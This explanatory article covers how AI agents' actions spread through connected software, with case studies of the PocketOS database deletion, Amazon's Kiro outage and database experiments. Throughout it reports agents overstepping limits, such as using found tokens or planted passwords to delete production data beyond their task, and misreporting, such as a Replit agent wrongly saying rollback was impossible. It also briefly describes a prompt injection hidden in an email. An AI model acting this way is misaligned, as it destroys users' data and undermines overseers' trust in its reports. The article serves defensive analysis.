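# How an AI agent's actions spread through connected APIs, SaaS products and code

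## How one change spreads through connected software

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with little or no approval of each step. A company might give an agent access to its customer records, billing software and code, and have it close a cancelled account or repair a fault. The agent does this by changing data that other programs also act on, so its changes can set off changes in other systems that nobody requested. A lasting change of this kind is called a side effect.

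Effects spread between systems long before AI agents existed, and they still do without AI. An agent adds connections to the ones a company already has and chooses which to use.

### How systems act on one another

Much business software is now SaaS (software as a service), which the vendor runs and customers use over the internet. Two large examples are Salesforce, for customer records, and ServiceNow, for IT requests and equipment. Other programs connect to such a product through its API (application programming interface), which lets them send it requests, such as to create an invoice or delete a storage volume. An API usually carries out a valid request at once, often without the confirmation prompt that a person would see on screen.

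A program normally needs an access token to make an API request. The token is a string that grants certain permissions, and its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. OAuth is a standard that lets users authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. When a user clicks "Allow", the application receives a token, so users often create tokens without noticing. Most tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief or an agent could use one that a developer left in a forgotten file.

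Some links pass changes on without a new request. A webhook is a message that one system automatically sends to another when an event occurs. For example, a customer records system can send one to a billing system when a salesperson marks a contract as signed. A database trigger is code stored in a database that runs whenever certain data changes. Business platforms have a similar feature called business rules, which automatically change records when a condition is met.

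Changes also spread through build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and publish code. These jobs usually download packages that strangers wrote. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their language models, was on the public Python package index for three hours. People and pipelines downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in those three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. One pipeline may fetch the same package many times a day, so the number of victims is lower than the number of downloads, but the figure gives an idea of how quickly a bad package can spread.

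Agents increasingly reach connected software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server gives agents access to a system through a list of operations, each described in ordinary language, and the agent's model chooses from the list. Connecting an agent to another product can now take a few lines of configuration, whereas a programmer used to write code for each link between two products.

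### Possible effects as a graph

Draw every system as a node, and draw an arrow from system *i* to system *j* if a change in *i* can change *j*. The result is a directed graph. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one system alters the behaviour or data of another; an arrow records that there is some coupling and leaves open how much. The blast radius of a change in *i* is the set of nodes that one can reach from *i* by following arrows:

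*R*(*i*) = { *j* : a path of arrows leads from *i* to *j* }

with *i* itself included. A cascade is what happens when a change really does travel along such a path, so that one change triggers a second and the second triggers further ones.

Suppose a company has five systems: customer records, billing, chat, a code repository and a cloud host. Customer records feed billing, and a build pipeline publishes new code from the repository to the host. These are the only two integrations, so only two of the 20 ordered pairs of source and target systems have a path.

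Now the company adds an agent that can read all five systems and write to all of them except chat. In the graph the agent is a sixth node, with five arrows coming in and four going out. Anything it reads in one of the five systems can affect what it writes to any of the four. That gives 20 combinations of source and target, or 16 after excluding the four in which both are the same system. Two of the 16 already had an integration, and the other 14 are new.

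| Where the change starts | Other systems in reach before | Other systems in reach with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Billing | Billing, repository, host |
| Billing | None | Customer records, repository, host |
| Chat | None | Customer records, billing, repository, host |
| Code repository | Host | Customer records, billing, host |
| Cloud host | None | Customer records, billing, repository |

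Chat now has the largest blast radius of the five systems, although previously nothing typed into it could alter any other system. The total number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. An agent that reads *r* systems and can write to *w* of them creates *w*(*r* − 1) pairs, so a sixth system with full access would raise the count from 16 to 25.

Most of these possible paths will never carry a change. For a chat message to alter the cloud host, the agent has to read the message during a task, the message has to influence the model's choice of action, that action has to be a write to the host, the token's scope has to cover it, and the host's API has to accept it. Consecutive arrows also don't always combine into a longer path. A new postal address in the customer records changes the next invoice, and an unpaid invoice might lead the agent to suspend the customer's server, but a new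 address does not by itself lead to a suspension. Reachability therefore gives an outer limit on how far a change can spread.

A dependency map records which systems, data and credentials a change in one place can affect. It shows the outer limit of a change's effects only if it is complete, and a missing connection does more harm than an extra one. In the PocketOS deletion, the effects of an agent's task in staging, the test environment, reached the company's live data and its backups. Teams can compile a map by reading the systems' rules or by making trial changes, but either method has to find connections like those between staging and live data.

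### Four channels

Effects spread through state (data), authority (credentials), content (text that an agent reads and acts on) and load (traffic). A defence against one of these channels may not work against another. For example, a backup can restore lost data but can't stop someone from using a stolen token.

Changes spread through state in a familiar way. When a clerk deletes a customer's record, for example, billing stops sending invoices. Changes can also spread through authority. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent, which an attacker then induces to make a private repository public. He also gives an example of spread through content, in which a hidden instruction in an email causes an assistant asked to summarise the thread to send its earlier attachments to an outsider. OWASP,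 a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, includes an example of spread through load in its scoring system for agent risks. In that scenario, agents mistake corrupted data for a temporary fault and retry until they overwhelm the core systems.

Three of the channels are as old as networked software, but content is mostly new as a channel. In an ordinary program, a sentence in an email does nothing unless a programming error lets it run as code. An agent takes instructions in sentences, and it can't reliably distinguish the ones its user meant as instructions from others in the material it reads.

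### A cascade without an agent

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025, much of that network failed for about three hours. No attacker or AI agent was involved. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

At 11:05 Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. Until then, users who asked for a list of columns saw only those of the tables in a database named "default". After the change, they also saw the columns of the underlying tables, which they had always been able to access. One automated query relied on the old behaviour because it did not specify a database. It ran every five minutes and wrote its results into a "feature file", the list of traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The additional columns more than doubled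 the number of rows the query returned. Cloudflare's systems then copied the file to every machine in the network, as they did with each new version.

On those machines, the proxy, which is the program that customer traffic passes through, loads the file. Its bot module set aside memory for at most 200 features, when about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the code didn't handle the error, so the proxy crashed. Within half an hour of the permissions change, visitors were getting error pages.

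The fault also affected other services. Workers KV, a data store, sends its requests through the same proxy, and Access, which companies use to log staff in to internal applications, depends on both. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page loads Turnstile, a bot check that was also down. Customers on an older version of the proxy saw no errors, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so any site with a rule to block bots would have turned away real people. This is arguably worse than a visible error because nothing on the machine indicates a fault.

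The engineers had trouble finding the cause. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster in stages, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on where it ran, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted on outside infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. For about an hour and a half, the team worked on Workers KV, which was downstream of the fault. They stopped the bad file at 14:24 and had an earlier version in place by 14:30.

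The repair led to a second disruption. From 14:40 to 15:30, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries arrived at once, and the load disrupted the dashboard again. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

Cloudflare announced that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users, among other remedies. That check would have stopped the failure at the proxy, whatever had caused the bad file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from six older incidents, including a faulty deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital that involved one server of eight, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where a single sensor fed the flight-control software. In all six, a system acted on information without an independent check, and the work treats this as the same failure as an agent making a tool call based on a poisoned document. The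 comparison seems right for a single link in a chain, but it doesn't address which links exist.

### What an agent changes

Engineers had built every link in the Cloudflare chain for a purpose before 11:05, and a patient person could have mapped the links in advance. With an agent, nobody designs the path. The company grants permissions, and the model chooses a sequence of actions as it works, which may differ when it gets the same request next week. A reviewer who reads the code before release can list what the agent has access to, but not the actions it will take.

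The security vendor Adversa AI also notes that agents form links to new tools and data sources at run time. It contrasts agents with traditional software, in which it says errors typically stay local because safeguards and human operators contain them. The Cloudflare outage is a fair reason to doubt that claim about traditional software, since it shows that errors there can also spread across a whole network. An agent differs in that the route isn't fixed until the agent acts.

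An agent can also send a dozen API requests in the time a person needs to read one confirmation box. SC Media, summarising OWASP's guidance, reports that compromises can spread faster than people can reason about them. The pipeline that spread Cloudflare's file also ran at machine speed, but it did one fixed thing, whereas an agent can act on a wrong guess in several systems before anybody has looked at the guess. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with direct access to tools, describes a similar danger, in which small conceptual mistakes can grow into system-level actions that nobody can reverse.

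An agent with a memory can also carry a fault from one task to another a month later, which adds an arrow between those tasks in the graph. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how this happens in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that keep notes between tasks. Unverified information gets into the saved state, and the agent later treats it as trusted context.

None of this requires an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, including 92 failures that no adversary triggered. Of those 92, 87 harmed a real party. These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident and harmless mistakes seldom become public. But accidents are a substantial part of the record, and security tests can miss them. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite that Kumar and colleagues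 compared with their catalogue, start with an attacker.

### OWASP's definition of cascading failures

OWASP (2025) calls this problem "Cascading Failures" and lists it as ASI08 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of the most critical risks of AI agents published in December 2025. The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes it as false signals that cascade "through automated pipelines with escalating impact". In a fuller release-candidate wording, which Sotiropoulos showed in January 2026, one error or hostile act "propagates across interlinked agents", and the harm grows as each agent acts in turn without a person's approval.

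When an agent makes a wrong write to a live system, webhooks, triggers and pipelines will carry the change onward even if no other agent is involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that a wrong output in a single-agent system produces an isolated error, which becomes a chain of errors only in a system with several agents. That holds if the output is a paragraph for a person to read, but not if it is a write to a live system.

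OWASP's scoring system comes closer to this. It defines the risk as a compromise of one agent with "cascading effects across multiple systems and connected SaaS applications". The routes it lists include ready-made integrations from services such as Zapier, which pass events from one SaaS product to the next. The definition is narrower in another way, because it covers only effects that begin with a security compromise and leaves out ordinary mistakes.

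In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI08, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert and run their automated playbooks, and the company cuts off its own network. The network would still go down if the detection agent were the only agent and a script isolated every machine named in its alerts.

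## The PocketOS deletion: a staging task that reached production and its backups

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud host Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted that volume while working on something else. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X the next day in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

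### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a "credential mismatch", which usually means that a password or key isn't the one a system expects. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.

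The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the `volumeDelete` operation and the ID of the production volume, which held the company's live data. The API deleted the volume and its backups without a confirmation step. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent came to send a production ID during a staging task. One possibility, suggested by the API's design, is that staging and production shared the volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, so deleting a shared volume would have affected both environments.

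Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The distinction makes little practical difference, because a coding agent usually runs with the developer's own permissions on the machine. It can read any file the developer can and use any working token it finds there. A dependency map that listed only the systems PocketOS had deliberately connected to Cursor would have missed the link to production. To find that link, someone would have had to search the files for tokens and work out what each one allowed.

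Other agents have done the same thing in experiments. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents restricted database accounts and planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agent saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those. In 23 of the 24, the database had first refused one of the agent's requests. Most of these agents were trying to complete a change the user had asked for, so they exceeded their permissions but not their task. The models were far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the rate is a poor guide to commercial agents. Still, the sequence closely matches what happened at PocketOS, where the agent also met an obstacle, searched, and used a credential it found.

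### Effects on systems the agent never touched

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Restoring it got the firms working again, but without the reservations or customer signups since January.

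Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories in Stripe, an online payment service, and from calendar entries and confirmation emails. The agent had not touched these records, and they were still correct. They held partial copies of each booking because somebody had connected these services to PocketOS. Integrations like these let a bad change spread further, but here they also preserved information that the main database had lost.

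Restoring the January backup caused a new problem because it reverted the database but not the systems connected to it. Crane wrote that customers who had joined in the past three months "now exist in Stripe (still being billed)" but had no account in the restored database. He expected the cleanup to take weeks.

No data in Stripe had changed, so a map of where writes can travel would not have shown this effect. The harm came from a mismatch between two sets of records. It could have spread further if, for example, PocketOS had run a script that cancelled every subscription without a matching account. The restore would then have caused cancellations in Stripe. A later case, EffectMatch, covers undoing a change across several systems.

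Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday and Farrant to Monday, possibly because of time zones. The losses in Crane's widely quoted post were temporary, but PocketOS and its customers still had an outage and a day of emergency manual work. Someone presumably also had to merge the weekend's new entries into the recovered database.

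### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens were not restricted by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", with full administrator rights. Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on 28 April. It lists four kinds of credential, three of them narrower than the one the agent found.

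| Credential | What it reaches | Could it reach the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | Yes; the agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if it was for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Only if it was for production |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approved | Only if the user had shared that project |

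Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources, but he seems to have been right about operations. In December 2026, Railway's *Public API* still described the first three kinds of token only by the resources they reach, and it listed no way to limit a token to domain operations or to read-only access. Customers had asked for such limits. In *API token read only access*, one customer replied to mariocodesforfun that they wanted a read-only token specifically for AI agents.

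This weakens Railway's argument that the right scope existed. PocketOS needed a token to manage its services' domains, presumably including the live ones. The narrowest token for that would have been a project token for production, and nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token can't delete volumes there. A staging token would have protected the database but could not have managed the live domains.

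Crane and Abdelwahab agree on how PocketOS ended up with such a powerful token. Crane wrote that nothing on Railway's token page warned him, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Railway's *Backups* supports him, and in December 2026 it still included the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He wrote that the old API path had "performed a cascading delete on the model", which made the backups look unavailable. This seems to mean that Railway's software deleted its entries for the backups along with its entry for the volume, so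 the dashboard showed no backups even though copies existed.

Both descriptions can be true. The backups that PocketOS could see and restore itself were deleted with the volume, while Railway had a copy that only its own staff could reach. But a customer could hardly have planned around that copy. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with him, recovery took 30 minutes, according to both men's public statements.

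A less fortunate customer had reported a similar loss eleven days earlier, on 13 April. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API operation and asked whether Railway had any snapshot. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups.

### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

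When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the software queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to restore it. This is a soft delete, which someone can reverse for a set time before the system erases the data. The agent called `volumeDelete`, which skipped the queue. The dashboard runs on the same API but called a different operation. A Railway employee explained this difference in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

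Cooper described the operation to ABC News as a "legacy endpoint" without the company's delayed-delete logic. Abdelwahab says it worked this way because build pipelines and deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out valid requests immediately. That was reasonable for scripts, because a programmer decides in advance what a script will delete and can test it first. Railway put the delay in the dashboard, where a person might click the wrong button. Like a person, an agent decides what to do as it works, but it uses the API designed for scripts.

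Within days, Railway changed the API so that volume deletions made through it would also wait 48 hours, as the company announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. It delayed the deletion of backups too, and Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token. Two weeks later, Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a widely used database program. The feature continuously copies a log of changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to the minute before a mistake.

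Guardrails, a feature Railway had released three weeks before the deletion, would not have helped because it had no rule about deletions. It let administrators block other members from creating public web domains or opening certain public network connections.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of operations. He concludes that with this setup "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent connected through the MCP server could still find an old account token on the developer's disk. The PocketOS agent wasn't restricted to the connections Railway had built for agents.

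### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. He published the answer as a confession, and much of the press coverage quoted it. The answer listed the rules the agent had violated and attributed the deletion to a guess that the request "would be scoped to staging only".

A language model writes an answer like this as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation would have included the rules, the request that deleted the volume and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever caused the model to send the request. The model can reread the record of its actions, but it can't inspect the computation that selected them. Its explanation of why it acted is therefore not evidence of its reasons, though its account of what it did is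 worth checking against the logs.

The rule quoted in the text forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a command in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent clearly acted against the rule's purpose, but the rule's wording did not cover this deletion. The admission in the text is therefore to breaking a broader rule than the one quoted.

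Agents can also be wrong about plain facts, such as whether deleted data can be recovered. Kaya and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In their own experiments, agents caused damage in 739 of the main trials, and at least 149 of those ended without a usable account of the damage. In most of those 149 trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting, but at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the state of the database before and after, and not to rely on the agent's report.

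Records made before and during the deletion would be better evidence of what led to it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses for insurers, lists the records that would have made this case clearer, including the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the credentials it used.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

Written instructions, both Cursor's standing instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules, failed to stop the chain at the start, when the agent set out to delete a volume. Kaya and colleagues saw a similar failure with Valkey, a database program in which every connection starts in database 0. They told the agents that production data was in database 0 and staging data in database 1. In 23 trials, an agent with a staging task still emptied database 0 because it cleared the current database without switching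 first. Instructions probably prevent some mistakes, but an enforced limit, such as a permission that the API checks, works even when the model ignores or misreads them.

Narrow token scopes apply when the request reaches the API. They follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the permissions that its work requires. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. The experiments also suggest that the choice of operations matters a great deal. Kaya and colleagues compared the default accounts with least-privilege ones, counting the trials in which agents permanently destroyed original records:

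| Database program | Default account | Least-privilege account |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |

On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted accounts lacked the commands that had caused nearly all the losses. On PostgreSQL, they could no longer drop or empty tables but could still delete rows, which many applications need to do. Some agents that were blocked from emptying a table deleted its rows instead.

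Crane asked for a confirmation step before deletion, one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. An ordinary prompt would not be enough, because an agent can bypass it as easily as a person can. The examples for Railway's command-line tool include a volume deletion with the flag `--yes`, which answers the prompt in advance. The check also has to be in the API, since the PocketOS agent didn't use the command-line tool for the deletion.

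Requiring confirmation has drawbacks, because nobody is available to approve actions when scripts run at night, and developers get tired of answering. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three who had turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. It reports that two of their agents deleted tables in production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so the company recorded no security incident, although the agents had the access to do much worse.

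A soft delete would have let the agent delete the volume but kept the data recoverable. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, inside a 48-hour recovery window, so PocketOS could probably have been back online the same afternoon. This was the easiest fix, because Railway had already built it for the dashboard and scripts could have kept running unattended. One drawback is that a deleted volume can still count towards a storage limit, which stopped the customer who posted *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* from redeploying a service.

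The recovery window also has to be long enough and cover the right operations. ClickHouse, another database program that Kaya and colleagues tested, keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes by default, which might have been too short for Crane. Railway's 48-hour window applies to a deleted volume but not to one that a customer wipes, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. The window also doesn't help when the volume is intact but the rows inside it are gone, which pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* in September 2026. Railway's support bot replied that it could not recover the data because the customer had never switched on backups.

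Separate backups limit the damage when other safeguards fail. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database at Amazon's cloud service and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. Kaya and colleagues point out that in this case, as in the Replit and PocketOS deletions, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Their experiments show that copies stored near the original are exposed. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses under the default accounts, the agent destroyed only a backup table stored beside the original, often to tidy up or free space.

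A separate backup also has to be recent. The three-month-old copy that PocketOS restored had survived the deletion, but its age caused the missing bookings and the mismatch with Stripe. A nightly copy would have reduced the gap to a day at most. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now recommends nightly copies and suggests sending them to another storage area at Railway or to a different provider. A different provider is safer for a company whose agents might find an account-wide Railway token, because that token could also give access to the storage area at Railway.

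## Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

In mid-December 2025, four months before the PocketOS deletion, a tool called Cost Explorer stopped working in one of the two regions that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs in mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they spend on cloud services. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused the interruption. Amazon blamed the permissions of the engineer using the agent.

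### The Cost Explorer interruption

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

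*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes the action as a CloudFormation teardown and replacement. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates and deletes sets of cloud resources from a written template, so one instruction can delete many resources. Engineers often rebuild a test environment this way because making a fresh copy can be quicker than finding the fault. In production, customers lose the service until the replacement works.

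Amazon replied on 20 February in a post titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". It called the interruption "an extremely limited event" that affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It said that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept running and that no customer had asked about the problem. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. In other statements, it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

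In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. The two sides disagree mostly about blame, but they also dispute the facts of a second outage, which Amazon employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so there does seem to have been a second event, though not necessarily at AWS.

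AWS also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. Amazon's statements don't make clear which happened. The difference matters because an engineer who was asked to approve the deletion had a chance to stop it.

The damage stayed small partly because Kiro deleted Cost Explorer, a system that few others need in order to run. Cost Explorer takes in data from many other services and reports on them.

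### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours, and Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed it to a faulty code deployment. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, someone deleted that reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) presents both this report and Amazon's reply.

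Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineering team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. It also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The line may have been deleted because Amazon wanted to hide a pattern, or because somebody had checked the claim and found it wrong.

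The agent based that advice on a stale page, and an engineer who followed it disrupted part of the store. The agent needed no write access, so a dependency map built from tokens and permissions would not have shown this path. Having a person make the change did not prevent the disruption, because the person trusted the agent's answer.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the extra checks apply to every change in those systems, whether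 a person or an AI tool wrote it.

### Permissions or the agent's choice

AWS's history supports Amazon's claim that a person could have caused the same kind of outage. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes an outage that began when a developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on live data. The process deleted records AWS used to manage load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers. Running load balancers worked normally at first, but when the management software next changed one, it lacked the records it needed and configured the load balancer wrongly. At the peak, 6.8% of running load balancers had problems, and AWS took almost 24 hours to restore normal service.

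In February 2017, an authorized employee mistyped one input to a command and removed too many servers from S3, AWS's storage service. S3 and other services that relied on it were down or impaired for about four hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that for the first two hours AWS couldn't update its status page, because the page's administration console also depended on S3. Both of these outages did far more harm than the one involving Kiro.

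A company can also fix its permissions. If a role can't delete a production environment, no agent, tired engineer or faulty script using that role can delete it. Narrower permissions helped in the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, though not on every program.

But the developer in 2012 touched live data by accident, and the employee in 2017 meant to remove only a few servers. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro deleted the environment on purpose to solve a problem. Companies routinely give engineers more permissions than a particular job needs and rely on their judgement not to use them. An engineer thinking of deleting a live service would usually consider the customers using it, or at least ask a colleague. If agents lack that judgement, permissions that were tolerable for years become dangerous once an agent inherits them. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that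 the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

The outage required both the permission and the decision to delete, so showing that the permission was wrong doesn't make the agent incidental. What would separate the two views is how often agents and people make destructive choices when they have equal access:

*p* = destructive actions ÷ all actions taken with that access

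Amazon's word "coincidence" is fair if *p* is about the same for agents as for people doing similar work. If *p* is ten times higher for agents, it matters a great deal whether an agent or a person uses the permissions.

Raw rates of destructive actions could make agents look safer than engineers, because engineers might give agents mostly routine edits and keep the dangerous repairs for themselves. Testers could remove that bias by giving both groups the same faults to repair in copies of a production system. But destructive choices are probably rare, and showing with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent actions without a bad one. Agents could feasibly perform that many, but paid engineers hardly could, so the figures for engineers would have to come from logs of their ordinary work.

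Those logs have to record whether a person or an agent made each change. AWS's permission system now has labels, called context keys, that distinguish human actions from agent actions. AWS product manager Liam Greenamyre discusses them in RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026). An administrator could also use the keys to block an agent from making a deletion that the engineer may still make by hand. That would end the practice of treating the agent as an extension of its operator, and it would be worth doing even before anyone has measured *p*.

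Even if agents make errors at the same rate as people, they will cause ten times as many outages if they make ten times as many changes. Amazon had been pushing its developers to use AI more, with a goal that 80% of them use it for coding at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes* that by November 2026 the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use.

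### Why incident counts give no rate

The largest recent count of accidents comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera. It covers 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, the security press, research and community threads. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records, and Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, and in 188 of those an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

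Cyera sells products for securing AI agents and assessing incidents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The three categories in its report add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The report also counts both of the alleged AWS outages and describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway had recovered the data a month earlier. The total of 188 is therefore rough, though these problems don't show that the cases were made up.

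Public databases have similar problems. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the Cost Explorer outage as *Incident 1442* (2026). The editors' description uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and includes Amazon's denial, but an automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause. Anyone who counts incidents by that field will attribute the outage to AI without considering Amazon's denial. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor with an AI-written summary of the same story. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", whereas the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.

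Cyera drew on both of these collections, so the outage appears in three sources. All three rely largely on one newspaper report and Amazon's reply to it.

Perfect records would still not give a failure rate. The number of incidents that become public depends on three things:

public incidents = *N* × *r* × *q*

*N* is the number of actions agents take, *r* is the share that do harm, and *q* is the share of harmful actions that become public. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. That spread would increase *N*. If agents made one million changes in one year and ten million in the next, while public incidents rose from 30 to 150, the rate per million changes would fall from 30 to 15.

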